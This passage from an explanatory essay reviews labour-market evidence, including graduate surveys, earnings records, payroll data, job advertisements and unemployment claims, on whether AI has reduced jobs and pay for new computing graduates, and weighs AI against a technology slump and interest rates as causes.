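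Fairlie and Wu found no such effect. Unemployment was 6.3% in the summer of 2022, 7.8% in 2024 and 7.3% in 2026, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). They then added graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no statistically significant increase in 2026.

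A rise of one point since 2022 could still matter, and a result that is not statistically significant does not prove that AI had no effect. If the CPS included 2,500 of these graduates each summer, the simple margin of error for a change between two summers would be about 1.4 points, so the survey would usually miss a true rise of one point. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four summers because they saw no agreed date for AI's arrival in the workplace. This baseline is also a problem, because three of those summers came after ChatGPT's release. If AI had already raised unemployment by 2024, then 2026 would look normal by comparison.

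Another weakness of the CPS for people this young is that the Census Bureau slightly alters ages in the public data to protect respondents' identities. According to a column in ThePrint, this affects employment figures for people in their early twenties more than for those aged 25 to 29.

Fairlie and Wu also used difference-in-differences to compare recent graduates with graduates aged 30 to 49 and with people aged 22 to 25 without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group. Older graduates are a sensible comparison if AI mostly replaces beginners. The comparison with young non-graduates is more doubtful and could bias the result in either direction. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* reports a long-term change in how many young people without degrees are in the labor force. If many of them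 have stopped looking for work, their unemployment rate is artificially low and graduates look worse by comparison. But *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* found that employment losses in AI-exposed occupations fell on young workers without degrees. In that case AI would have hurt the comparison group too, and the comparison would understate its effect on graduates.

Finally, Fairlie and Wu found no significant difference in 2026 unemployment between occupations more and less exposed to AI, but some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations where work could be done remotely. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* found a small rise in unemployment, of 0.55 percentage points, among graduates in more exposed occupations. A second method gave a rise of 0.42 points, which could be due to chance. The CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job,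 so this rise consists of people who had lost or left jobs in those occupations. Neither study can therefore properly measure the difficulty faced by people who trained as programmers but have never been hired as one.

### How computing could decline while the average holds steady

Fairlie and Wu's result covers all majors, and computing graduates are too small a share of the total to affect it much. Suppose one young graduate in twenty studied computing, and that group's unemployment rate doubled from 6% to 12% while everyone else's stayed the same. The overall rate would rise by only 0.3 points, far too little for the CPS to detect.

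Some of the decline might not appear as unemployment. Computing graduates who begin a master's degree because they can't find work drop out of Fairlie and Wu's sample, which excludes students. Others may take jobs outside computing, although Eckhardt and Goldschlag found little sign of this up to 2024. TechSpot notes that a company can hire fewer beginners without raising unemployment if those beginners find work elsewhere. Steady unemployment among graduates is therefore compatible with the Stanford payroll estimate that Hollingsworth and Forster cite. That estimate puts employment of workers in their early twenties in AI-exposed occupations 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed fields.

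## Earnings records linked to degrees

Colleges record who earned which degree, and American employers report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance. Researchers can link these records to see which graduates found paid work and what they earned, without a survey.

The Census Bureau links degrees to earnings in its Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes (PSEO) data. Participating colleges and state university systems send in their degree records, and the bureau matches each graduate to employers' earnings reports. Because it has reports from many states, it can follow someone who studies in Maryland and works in Virginia. Bryant's comparison at Western Washington University relied on one state's records, so it could count a graduate who worked in another state as jobless.

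Earnings records still miss some graduates. Self-employed people have no employer to report their pay, so a freelance programmer or startup founder can look unemployed. Graduates who leave the country have no American earnings, so they may also appear to be out of work, whereas a household survey omits them altogether. The data also exclude graduates of colleges that don't take part. If selective private universities are the least likely to take part, the results describe a less privileged group than computing graduates as a whole.

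Earnings records show an employer's industry and the total it paid someone, but not the job title or, in most states, the hours worked. They also don't show why someone has no earnings, so a graduate who started a master's degree looks the same as one who applied for jobs and didn't get one.

Researchers can also get people's majors from a survey. *College Majors and Earnings Growth*, a Census Bureau working paper, matches majors reported in the American Community Survey to employers' job records. This method can include graduates of any college, but only those whose households were surveyed, so it would cover few people from any one graduating year and major.

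### Ranking majors by exposure

Orr, Tucker and Warren used the PSEO data in *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper published in September 2026. The study led to the headlines about a recession-like job market for some new graduates.

They first gave each major an AI exposure score, based on the occupations its recent graduates had entered before large language models became widely available. They took those occupations from the American Community Survey.

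Basing the score on earlier graduates' jobs matters because AI could change which jobs later graduates get. If computing graduates began working in restaurants after 2022, a score based on their new jobs would make computing look less exposed just when its graduates were faring worst. The drawback is that the score describes the work as it used to be. The Economic Innovation Group's *How students and recent grads are responding to the rise of AI* points out that the mix of tasks in exposed occupations may be changing in ways that leave plenty for new graduates to do.

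Orr and colleagues ranked the majors from least to most exposed and divided them into ten groups, which they kept fixed throughout. Hill (2026) reports in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that they list 142 majors with at least 1,000 graduates each between 2018 and 2022, and that their statistical analysis also includes smaller fields and double majors. Palmer reports that computer science, engineering, accounting and journalism are among the most exposed majors, and nursing and education are among the least.

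A ranking like this depends on how one scores a task. Mark's Math's *Graduation Disruption* (2026), a mathematician's reanalysis of the paper's data by major, describes four measures the paper uses. The first is based on whether AI could halve the time a task takes. The second covers only each occupation's core tasks. The third uses records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, and the fourth is the share of a major's graduates who work in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

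### The comparison between majors

The employment measure counts graduates as employed if they had any job for any length of time, even a week of café shifts, in the quarter after graduating. For someone who finished in May, that quarter is July to September, several months before colleges stop collecting data on graduates' first destinations.

The method is a form of difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the regression is:

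Y(i) = a(m) + b(t) + c(g,t) + e(i)

Y(i) is the outcome for graduate i, such as having a job or not. The term a(m) is the usual level for major m, which accounts for computing graduates normally earning more than English graduates. The term b(t) is whatever affected graduates of all majors who finished at time t, such as a general slowdown. The last term, e(i), is everything particular to that person.

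The estimate of interest is c(g,t), the additional change for exposure group g at time t. It is set to zero for the less exposed majors, which serve as the comparison, and for everyone who graduated in 2022, the benchmark year. If c is −0.05 for the most exposed group in a later period, its graduates' chance of having a job fell five percentage points more than that of less exposed graduates.

### Results for the most exposed majors

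Among graduates in the most AI-exposed tenth of majors, employment fell by five points, the main employment result, and initial earnings fell by 13%. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors are working retail*, specifies that these are full-quarter earnings. In Census Bureau statistics, that term usually means pay from a job the worker also held in the quarters before and after, so graduates starting work a few weeks late should not explain the fall in earnings.

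Together, the two results imply a larger loss in average earnings than either does alone. Suppose 80% of these graduates would otherwise have had a job, but only 75% do, and those with jobs earn 13% less. Average earnings across the whole group, counting people without work as earning nothing, then fall by about 18%.

About half of the 13% fall in earnings came from lower pay within the industries that hired these graduates, and half from a shift between industries. Fewer graduates went into information or professional, scientific and technical services, and more went into retail, hotels and restaurants. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 90% of employed graduates work in professional industries for $18,000 a quarter and 10% work in shops and restaurants for $6,000, an average of $16,800. If nine of every 100 graduates move from professional industries to shops and restaurants,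 the average falls by about 6%. If professional pay also drops to $16,650, the total fall is about 13%. So if the pay gap between industries is that wide, a shift of fewer than one graduate in ten can account for half of the earnings loss.

Some computer-science graduates who can't find entry-level software jobs surely end up as grocery cashiers, as Gioino imagines. But the records classify workers by employer, not by job, so someone who maintains an online shop's website may count as a retail worker. This is a less likely explanation for the shift into restaurants, though some of those workers could be master's students earning money in the evenings.

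The fall in average pay within industries could also have several causes. Employers may have offered less for the same work, hired fewer developers and more support staff, or given people fewer hours.

The effects were smaller the longer graduates had been out of college. Graduates who entered the labor market after ChatGPT's release also changed jobs more often, which suggests that some took a poor first job and then moved to a better one. Neither employment nor earnings had fully recovered by the end of the data, but these classes had left college too recently to tell whether they will. Computing graduates may have further to catch up than most, since *College Majors and Earnings Growth* found that their pay normally grows at least as fast as that of other majors.

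### How computing majors fared

The 13% is an average for a group of majors, and the loss for computer science alone could be larger or smaller. Mark's Math plots each major's change in employment between 2022 and 2024 against its exposure to AI. Many branches of computing and engineering are highly exposed, and employment fell for computing majors. It also fell for every major whose exposure was more than one standard deviation above the average on the measure based on halving the time a task takes. More exposed majors generally did worse under all four measures of exposure.

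If the scores follow a bell curve, about 23 of the 142 majors are that far above average. All of them moving in the same direction is weaker evidence than 23 independent results would be. Computer science, software engineering and information systems graduates apply to many of the same companies, so one bad year at those companies would push all three majors down. Some less exposed majors, such as intercultural and international studies, also lost ground, presumably for reasons that had little to do with AI.

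The regression measures only changes. Mark's Math also added the New York Fed's figures for median early-career pay, which show that computing majors still earned more than most other majors in 2024.

These results are worse than those from NACE's surveys, in which average starting pay for computing graduates dropped by only 2.7% for the class of 2024. Most of the difference probably comes from who is in each average. NACE's figure covers people in full-time jobs who disclosed their salary, so it is unlikely to include a computing graduate working in a restaurant, while the earnings records do include that graduate. The results from earnings records also compare exposed majors with less exposed ones, so flat pay in computing counts as a relative loss if pay elsewhere rises.

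The two kinds of evidence seem to agree more closely on employment. The Economist's comparison of college survey results found a relative fall of 5.1 points in full-time work in the most exposed fields. Earnings records show a similar fall, which makes it much less likely that non-response bias produced the survey result. The agreement is weaker than it looks, though, because the survey figure covers only full-time work, while the earnings figure covers any work. Both estimates also start from 2022, an unusually good year.

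Further study could also explain part of the fall, because the earnings records count graduates as not working if they went on to another course and had no paid job.

### AI or the technology slump

*Graduating into Disruption* describes a "fairly immediate and concentrated deterioration" after ChatGPT's release. The size of the decline also partly tracked exposure to AI. Hill, an education-technology analyst, notes that employment fell most in the most exposed tenth of majors and less in other exposed groups. This kind of gradient would be expected if AI caused the decline, but not if graduate hiring had slowed generally.

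A slump in the technology industry could also produce a gradient. Majors with high exposure scores tend to send many graduates to technology companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Graduates also moved out of the industries where those cutbacks were concentrated. The four exposure measures don't separate this explanation from AI, because all of them rank computing work high. Hill concludes that the study cannot show how much of the damage came from AI rather than other causes.

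Accounting is a better test. Most accounting graduates never work for a technology company, so a technology slump should have little effect on them, but AI might still hurt them. If accounting's exposure to AI is far enough above average to put it among the majors in which employment always fell, that is some evidence that AI is a cause. The evidence would be stronger if accounting had been holding steady before 2022. But accounting has its own problems, and a regression using only exposed majors with few graduates in technology would be more convincing than any single field.

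Hill points out that pay in the most exposed group had already weakened before ChatGPT, and then weakened much more, so some of the later fall might have happened anyway. If relative earnings had been falling by 2% a year before 2022, two more years at that rate would account for about four points of a 13% fall by 2024, leaving about nine for AI and anything else that began after 2022. Even nine could be too many if the earlier fall was the start of a technology slump that then got worse.

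The regression's charts also cannot show whether exposed graduates began to fall behind in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, or at the very end of the year. The regression uses the whole year as its benchmark and sets it to zero, so the line is flat for 2022 whatever happened.

An immediate effect is also a little hard to explain, because AI tools could do so little in early 2023. Employers might have held back on hiring because they expected better tools, or because borrowing costs rose at about the same time.

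*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) partly checks the effect of borrowing costs. Tucker, who also co-wrote the paper above, used matched records of employers and workers to follow 22- to 24-year-olds by industry and state instead of by major. Their employment fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations, mainly because employers hired fewer people rather than because they laid more off.

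Tucker then estimated that up to a quarter of the young workers' relative decline came from monetary policy shocks, which usually means interest-rate changes that markets did not expect. That would be up to about three percentage points of the 12% fall. He found no evidence that these shocks explained the rapid drop in hiring where exposure was highest.

This estimate weakens the case for blaming interest rates alone, but it doesn't measure much of the technology correction's effect. Economists define a shock narrowly, so the estimate may miss the effect of rate rises that everyone expected. It also doesn't cover cuts that companies would have made at any interest rate because they hired too many people in 2021. The estimate is for young workers in certain industries, with or without degrees, so it can't simply be subtracted from the losses of computing graduates.

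Hiring in the exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, according to Gioino, though from a smaller base of jobs. As in Singapore, the timing fits a one-time reduction in the junior workforce better than a steady replacement of beginners by AI. Either AI or the end of a hiring boom could have caused such a reduction.

Hill had thought it too early to judge, but the new evidence persuaded him that AI is probably making things worse for people starting their careers. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence as a whole, but the 13% figure is best taken as the total relative loss for exposed graduates since 2022. AI's share of that loss is unknown.

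### Two decades of graduates in North Carolina

Townsend's *Computer Science and the Future*, a study from North Carolina's commerce department, covers only computer science. It uses the state's linked education and employment records to follow bachelor's graduates of the University of North Carolina's campuses from 2004 onwards. The number of computer-science graduates grew from 376 in 2010 to 1,944 in 2024, and their share of all bachelor's degrees rose from just over 1% to 4.6%.

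Townsend looked at where graduates worked two and ten years after finishing, in four sectors: information, finance, manufacturing, and professional and business services. For the class of 2023, the share working in each sector after two years fell. Average pay after inflation fell in every sector except finance. The share working in professional and business services, the largest employer of these graduates, had already fallen for the class of 2022.

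The class of 2023 reached the two-year mark in 2025, so its weaker results suggest that the trouble lasted beyond the first few months. The earlier classes also show how much the market for programmers can change without AI. Manufacturing was the second-largest employer of new computing graduates until the class of 2009, then declined steadily. Finance's share rose from about 10% for the class of 2004 to nearly 18% for the class of 2022.

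The share of graduates working in professional and business services ten years after graduation also fell between the classes of 2014 and 2015. Those classes reached the ten-year mark in 2024 and 2025, so the drop coincided with the one among new graduates. If AI mainly replaces beginners, people with ten years' experience should have been safer. A drop in both groups looks more like a general fall in the sector's hiring, although this is only one sector and one year.

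State wage records normally cover only jobs within the state. A graduate who takes a job in Seattle is missing from them, so the share working in North Carolina can fall without graduates' job prospects getting worse. Graduates could also have moved into sectors other than these four. Neither possibility explains why pay fell for those who stayed, but the growth in the number of graduates might. With five times as many computer-science graduates as in 2010, employers can fill vacancies at lower pay, and some of the additional graduates may be weaker programmers.

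Townsend suggests that the class of 2023 could be a turning point but does not attribute the change to AI. She leaves open whether the change is a temporary adjustment or the start of a longer decline.

### What England's tax records can show so far

England's Longitudinal Education Outcomes (LEO) data are more complete. They link people's education to tax records and include income from self-employment, so a freelance programmer who would be missing from American earnings reports counts as working. They cover every English university and include students who went on to further study.

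Earnings records are published with a delay, so the Department for Education's *Graduate labour market outcomes (LEO)* only has earnings up to the tax year that ended in April 2024. Its main figures describe people who graduated in 2017/18, five years after they finished. Their median earnings were £33,300, 2.3% more after inflation than the previous tax year's figure. The share in sustained work or further study fell by 0.8 percentage points to 88.3%. Because these figures cover all subjects and people in their mid-twenties, we can learn very little from them about first jobs in computing.

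By the same count, the latest class with results one year after graduation is that of 2021/22. Its members left university a few months before ChatGPT was released, but their earnings are from the tax year that began in April 2023, after the release. These earnings could show an early effect of AI on people already looking for work or just starting, but they aren't a clean baseline from before ChatGPT, and they don't cover people who graduated after its release.

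LEO's earnings figures could also hide a longer job search, because the Department for Education scales up earnings from part of a year to a full year. A computing graduate who spends six months unemployed and then earns £15,000 in the other six is recorded as earning £30,000, the same as a classmate who earned £30,000 over the whole year. The department does not adjust earnings for part-time hours, so a move from full-time programming to part-time bar work would lower the figures. Researchers would need to look at the employment rate as well as pay to detect a slump that mainly delays people's first jobs.

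The next annual data release should include earnings one year after graduation for the class of 2022/23, the first to graduate after ChatGPT came out. The same figures for the class of 2024/25, which entered the job market when much better coding tools were in use, will come two releases later.

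## Payrolls, job advertisements and what employers say

Payroll records and job advertisements don't show what anyone studied, so they can't show how many computing graduates found a first job. They are more useful for finding the cause of a decline, because they show which occupations employers reduced, which age groups were affected, and whether companies hired fewer people or dismissed more. Employers' own explanations are less reliable evidence of the cause, although they seem more direct.

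### Young workers on company payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the source of the Stanford estimate that employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations is 19% too low. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. It includes only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that clients joining or leaving ADP would not distort the totals. This left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. In the previous version of the study (2025), 250,000 to 350,000 of the employees were aged 22 to 25. The Current Population Survey reaches only about 50,000 employed people of all ages each month.

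Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers that each group had at the start, the exposed group now has 89 and the less exposed group has 110:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

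Employment in the exposed group is 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as the other group. By the same calculation, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Nearly half of the 19% shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it is not a count of lost jobs. The calculation can show a large shortfall even when total employment hasn't changed. If each group starts with 100 workers, and ten people who would have taken exposed jobs take less exposed ones instead, the groups end up with 90 and 110, a shortfall of 18%. In the data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9%.

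Many of the exposed occupations, such as customer service, accounting and reception work, also have little to do with computing. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths barely changed, and removing technology firms reduced it only slightly. A slump confined to the technology industry therefore can't explain the overall pattern, although it could explain much of what happened to programmers.

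By September 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, according to the previous version of the study. In October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, still showed large declines for this group, along with modest declines for slightly older developers and growth for the rest.

That seems to conflict with the Economic Innovation Group's finding that the number of graduates aged 22 to 27 in computer occupations was flat for much of 2023 and 2024. But the Economic Innovation Group's figure includes older workers and a wider range of computing jobs. Graduates may also have moved to employers that the payroll sample misses, since it has very few firms with under ten employees and none that started after January 2021. At Carnegie Mellon, the biggest technology companies hired a smaller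 share of graduates while the total number of employers grew, which fits such a shift. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's clients may still not represent new businesses well.

The decline in jobs exposed to AI has continued, though slowly. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, an update from ADP's research arm, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier and had been shrinking for 34 months in a row. Employment of the same age group in the least exposed jobs was flat.

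### Fewer hires rather than more dismissals

A company's young workforce can shrink because it hires fewer people or because more of them leave. To distinguish between the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated how many people were hired and how many left over a year, each as a share of the number employed at the start of that year. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their employers, and departure rates have fallen at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. The gap in employment opened because companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs.

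This makes the payroll data more relevant to new graduates, because a cut in hiring hurts people looking for their first job more than dismissals would. But a 25-year-old moving from one company to another also counts as a hire, so the hiring rate doesn't measure first jobs alone.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries by age or AI exposure. Young software developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay for a time, possibly because companies had stopped hiring lower-paid beginners. Base salary leaves out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a programmer's pay.

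### Delegating work to AI and working with it

If AI is replacing beginners, their employment should fall most in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with data from Anthropic, which sorts conversations with its Claude model by whether people use it to automate a task or to complement their own work. People automate a task when they ask Claude to format a document or keep pasting in error messages until a program works, and complement their work when they ask it to explain a concept or check their own code.

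Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower in occupations where the use of AI to automate work was one standard deviation above average. The effect shrank steadily with age, to under one point for workers over 50. Using AI to complement workers had no clear effect on young workers' employment and a small positive effect for workers in their forties.

This is some of the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because it is hard to see why a general slowdown in hiring would match the way people use Claude. However, the data show what the task is but not who is doing it. A senior engineer who delegates routine coding to Claude could be replacing a junior colleague, but a student who gets Claude to do a programming assignment would look much the same in the data. Programmers' tasks may also be easy to delegate to Claude for the same reasons that companies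 had already found them easy to outsource.

Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs also fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most. Those states may have more technology companies, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effects of the industry's other troubles.

### Where the payroll result weakens

The table shows, in percentage points, how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Each row after the first adjusts for another difference between those occupations. One column uses firms with records since 2018, and the other the larger sample of firms with records since 2021.

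| Adjustment | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for education cuts the estimate by half or more. The margin of error is then about 11 points in the first column and 15 in the second, so neither estimate can be distinguished from zero.

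Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduate jobs have suffered. AI is good at knowledge that people learn from courses and textbooks, so a high share of graduates may be part of what makes an occupation vulnerable. In that case, the adjustment removes some of AI's real effect. But if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or demand for them fell for some other reason, the smaller, adjusted estimate is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as the ends of a range.

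For computing graduates, the more relevant comparison is with other graduates. In every occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI, at most 35% of workers have degrees, so the headline result largely compares office workers with cleaners, movers and construction laborers. In occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, but the gap between more and less exposed jobs was much smaller than in the headline result. The payroll data therefore support the claim that entry-level graduate jobs became scarcer more strongly than the claim that AI hurt computing graduates more than other graduates.

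The gap is also smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, employment of the youngest workers grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. The difference in the ADP payroll sample was 13.2 points. The survey's margin of error runs from a gap of 5.5 points to a small advantage for exposed workers, so even the largest gap in that range is less than half the ADP figure.

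Most of the disagreement is in education, health care and public administration, and changes to the survey's population weights explain part of it. In professional, information and financial services, where many computing graduates work, the gaps were 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The survey estimate has a wide margin of error, from 7 to 35 points, but it suggests that the decline in these industries is not limited to ADP's clients.

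Another check has become less convincing since the study first appeared. Earlier versions highlighted a comparison of different jobs within the same company, which removes the effect of anything that hits the whole company, such as a bad year for sales. It showed a 16% relative decline in employment for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen later improved how they match job titles to occupations. The within-company results still pointed in the same direction, but they depended more on how the calculation was set up. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they acknowledge that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

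### Job advertisements for beginners and experienced staff

If AI were replacing beginners in particular, companies should have cut advertisements for junior jobs more than for senior ones. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) tests this using more than 238 million American job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025. The company Lightcast collected the advertisements online and used each job's title and description to infer how much experience it required.

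Job advertisements in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They then fell roughly in parallel for junior and senior posts, but the decline in junior posts leveled off sooner. Iscenko and Curto Millet conclude that higher interest rates explain the decline better than AI does. Both work at Google, which sells AI products and would benefit from that conclusion. The Stanford study also has a commercial connection. ADP supplied its data and helps fund the lab, but has the right to review the paper only for confidential information.

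Even if companies cut junior and senior hiring equally, the number of young workers can fall more than the number of older ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet give the example of an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the 22-year-olds turn 23 and no one replaces them, so the 22-to-25 age group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because the people who age into each group replace those who age out.

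A much smaller cut in hiring would produce the payroll figures. In the same imaginary occupation, hiring 11% fewer 22-year-olds every year for four years would shrink the youngest group by 11% and leave the others almost unchanged. So older workers' employment holding up does not show that employers singled out beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree. People start those jobs at similar ages whether or not the occupation is exposed to AI, so ageing should affect exposed and unexposed occupations about equally. They also find that firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed occupations by more than they would need to keep their numbers steady. The ageing argument also explains only why a hiring cut hurts the young most, not why hiring fell more in exposed occupations. The cause of that larger fall could be AI, interest rates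 or something else.

A larger study of advertisements, *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* by Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, supports a position between the two. It uses 368 million Lightcast advertisements from 2016 to 2025 to compare occupations in the same metropolitan area, industry and month. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 8.6% relative to less exposed ones. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people actually use AI models, rather than those where AI could in theory do the work.

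Cerina and colleagues attribute this fall to ChatGPT's release but find that the release had no effect on the mix of junior and senior posts. Junior advertisements in exposed occupations did fall considerably more than senior ones, so the researchers evidently think something else caused that difference. If they are right, AI reduced demand for exposed workers at all levels, and new graduates suffered most because they were the ones looking for jobs.

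Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to graduate hiring. A company might fill 200 places from a single advertisement, or hire its summer interns without advertising at all, so Lightcast's data might not show a cut in either kind of hiring. A job advertised for a "junior" developer may go to someone with three years' experience. Some employers also advertise jobs they have little intention of filling, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI may encourage this by making advertisements easier to write.

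### The recovery in software vacancies

Demand for programmers has recently picked up. Advertisements for software developers on the jobs site Indeed grew faster than those for other occupations over the year to July 2026, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 15% rise in American software listings, led by senior and AI-related roles.

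This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies no longer need programmers. It is less reassuring for beginners, who can't apply for most senior jobs. Vacancies can also grow and still be far below their peak. If advertisements fall from 100 to 60 and then rise by 15%, they reach only 69.

AI would produce this pattern if it made experienced programmers more productive and reduced the need for juniors. But companies recovering from any slump might hire experienced people first, who need less training, and turn to graduates once they feel confident enough to plan ahead. If that is happening now, junior vacancies should rise in the next year or two, whereas if AI is the reason, they should stay low even as total demand for software rises.

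### Why employers' explanations are weak evidence

Most employers say AI has had little effect on how many people they employ. SIEPR cites Census Bureau data in which only 5% of firms report any effect, split equally between gains and losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity.

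A count of firms is weak evidence about computing graduates, though, because it gives a four-person bakery the same weight as a technology company that hires a thousand programmers. If only a few large companies had cut their graduate programs because of AI, computing graduates would notice immediately, but the share of firms reporting an effect would hardly change.

Surveys of graduate recruiters cover employers that are more relevant, but far fewer of them. The Institute of Student Employers, a British association of organizations that recruit students and graduates, surveyed 144 organizations in 2026. Only some of those were technology employers, so one large company can dominate any figure for their hiring. For example, if 17 technology companies hired 50 graduates each and another hired 1,000, halving the largest intake would reduce total hiring by 27%, even though hiring at the other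 17 stayed the same.

NACE projects an average starting salary of $81,535 for computer-science graduates in the class of 2026. The projection is based on what 150 employers plan to pay, not on salaries actually paid, and it doesn't measure the number of jobs. An employer could later hire half as many programmers as it planned without changing the projected salary.

Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. A chief executive who announces layoffs can impress investors by crediting AI, whereas saying that the company hired too many people in 2021 would mean admitting a mistake. SIEPR reports that industry leaders and economists are skeptical of such announcements. Some companies also cut staff to free up money for AI investments. These cuts would not have happened without AI, but they don't mean AI can do the work of the people who left.

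Employers also have reasons to play down AI's effect on hiring. Saying that software has replaced graduates would be bad publicity for a company that recruits on campuses, and it could upset the remaining staff. Many employers may not know what effect AI has had. Human resources executives say that AI's effects show up more in merged roles and in hiring that never happens than in layoffs, according to SIEPR. A manager who decides not to replace a junior developer may have been thinking about AI, the budget and a lack of orders. Nobody records the reason when a vacancy never opens.

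For this reason, some researchers compare what companies did before and after they began using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) identified adopters by their advertisements for staff to introduce generative AI, then used résumés to follow employment at more than 280,000 American firms. After adoption, junior employment fell sharply relative to firms that had not adopted AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarizes another of Hosseini and Lichtinger's findings, that advertisements for junior jobs increasingly left out tasks exposed to AI, even within the same occupation. This is closer to direct evidence that AI is replacing junior workers than a fall in vacancies is.

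Other comparisons of adopters point the other way. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed jobs in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether their employer encouraged them to use AI. An American study that SIEPR cites found that firms' total employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI. Companies choose when to adopt AI, so all these results could partly reflect which companies adopt it. A growing firm can afford both AI and new staff, while one under pressure to save money may buy AI and stop hiring graduates.

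## Unemployment claims and career profiles: did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

If AI caused the decline in exposed jobs, the decline should have begun only after employers had AI tools. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the decline to early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November. The paper uses claims for unemployment benefits, LinkedIn profiles and university syllabi. Its first version was written in January 2026, and a much longer October version adds a test of interest rates and narrows some of the original claims. Frank has been affiliated with Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which helped fund the work, and with the Stanford lab behind the payroll study.

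### Unemployment claims since 2015

Every month, American states report how many people are claiming unemployment benefits and what kind of work they last did. The reports cover all regular claimants, so they have no sampling error, but they sort people into only 22 broad occupation groups. Frank and colleagues used the reports from January 2015 to October 2025 to calculate what they call unemployment risk:

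risk = (4 × claimants) ÷ (4 × claimants + people employed)

The states count claimants in one week of the month, and multiplying by four roughly scales that count to the whole month. If a state has 1,000 claimants from computing jobs and 96,000 people working in them, the risk is 4,000 / (4,000 + 96,000), or 4%. Most people who claim in one week probably claim in the next week too, so the true share is nearer 1%. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing occupations and years than as an unemployment rate.

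The table shows the average risk in some of the groups, along with their AI exposure on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Occupation group | AI exposure | 2015–19 | 2020–21 | 2022 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.74 | 3.8% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Office and administrative support | 0.60 | 3.3% | 9.2% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Business and financial | 0.52 | 3.1% | 5.7% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
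| Architecture and engineering | 0.49 | 3.4% | 7.6% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Arts and entertainment | 0.47 | 5.0% | 14.7% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Construction | 0.07 | 11.8% | 16.9% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

People in occupations exposed to AI are usually much less likely to claim unemployment benefits than people in unexposed ones. That gap shrank sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 and 2024. In the most exposed occupations, unemployment risk began rising in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. If AI were the cause, the risk should have risen faster after the release. Computing had the largest increase of any group. The timing was the same when Frank and colleagues measured exposure by what people use Claude for.

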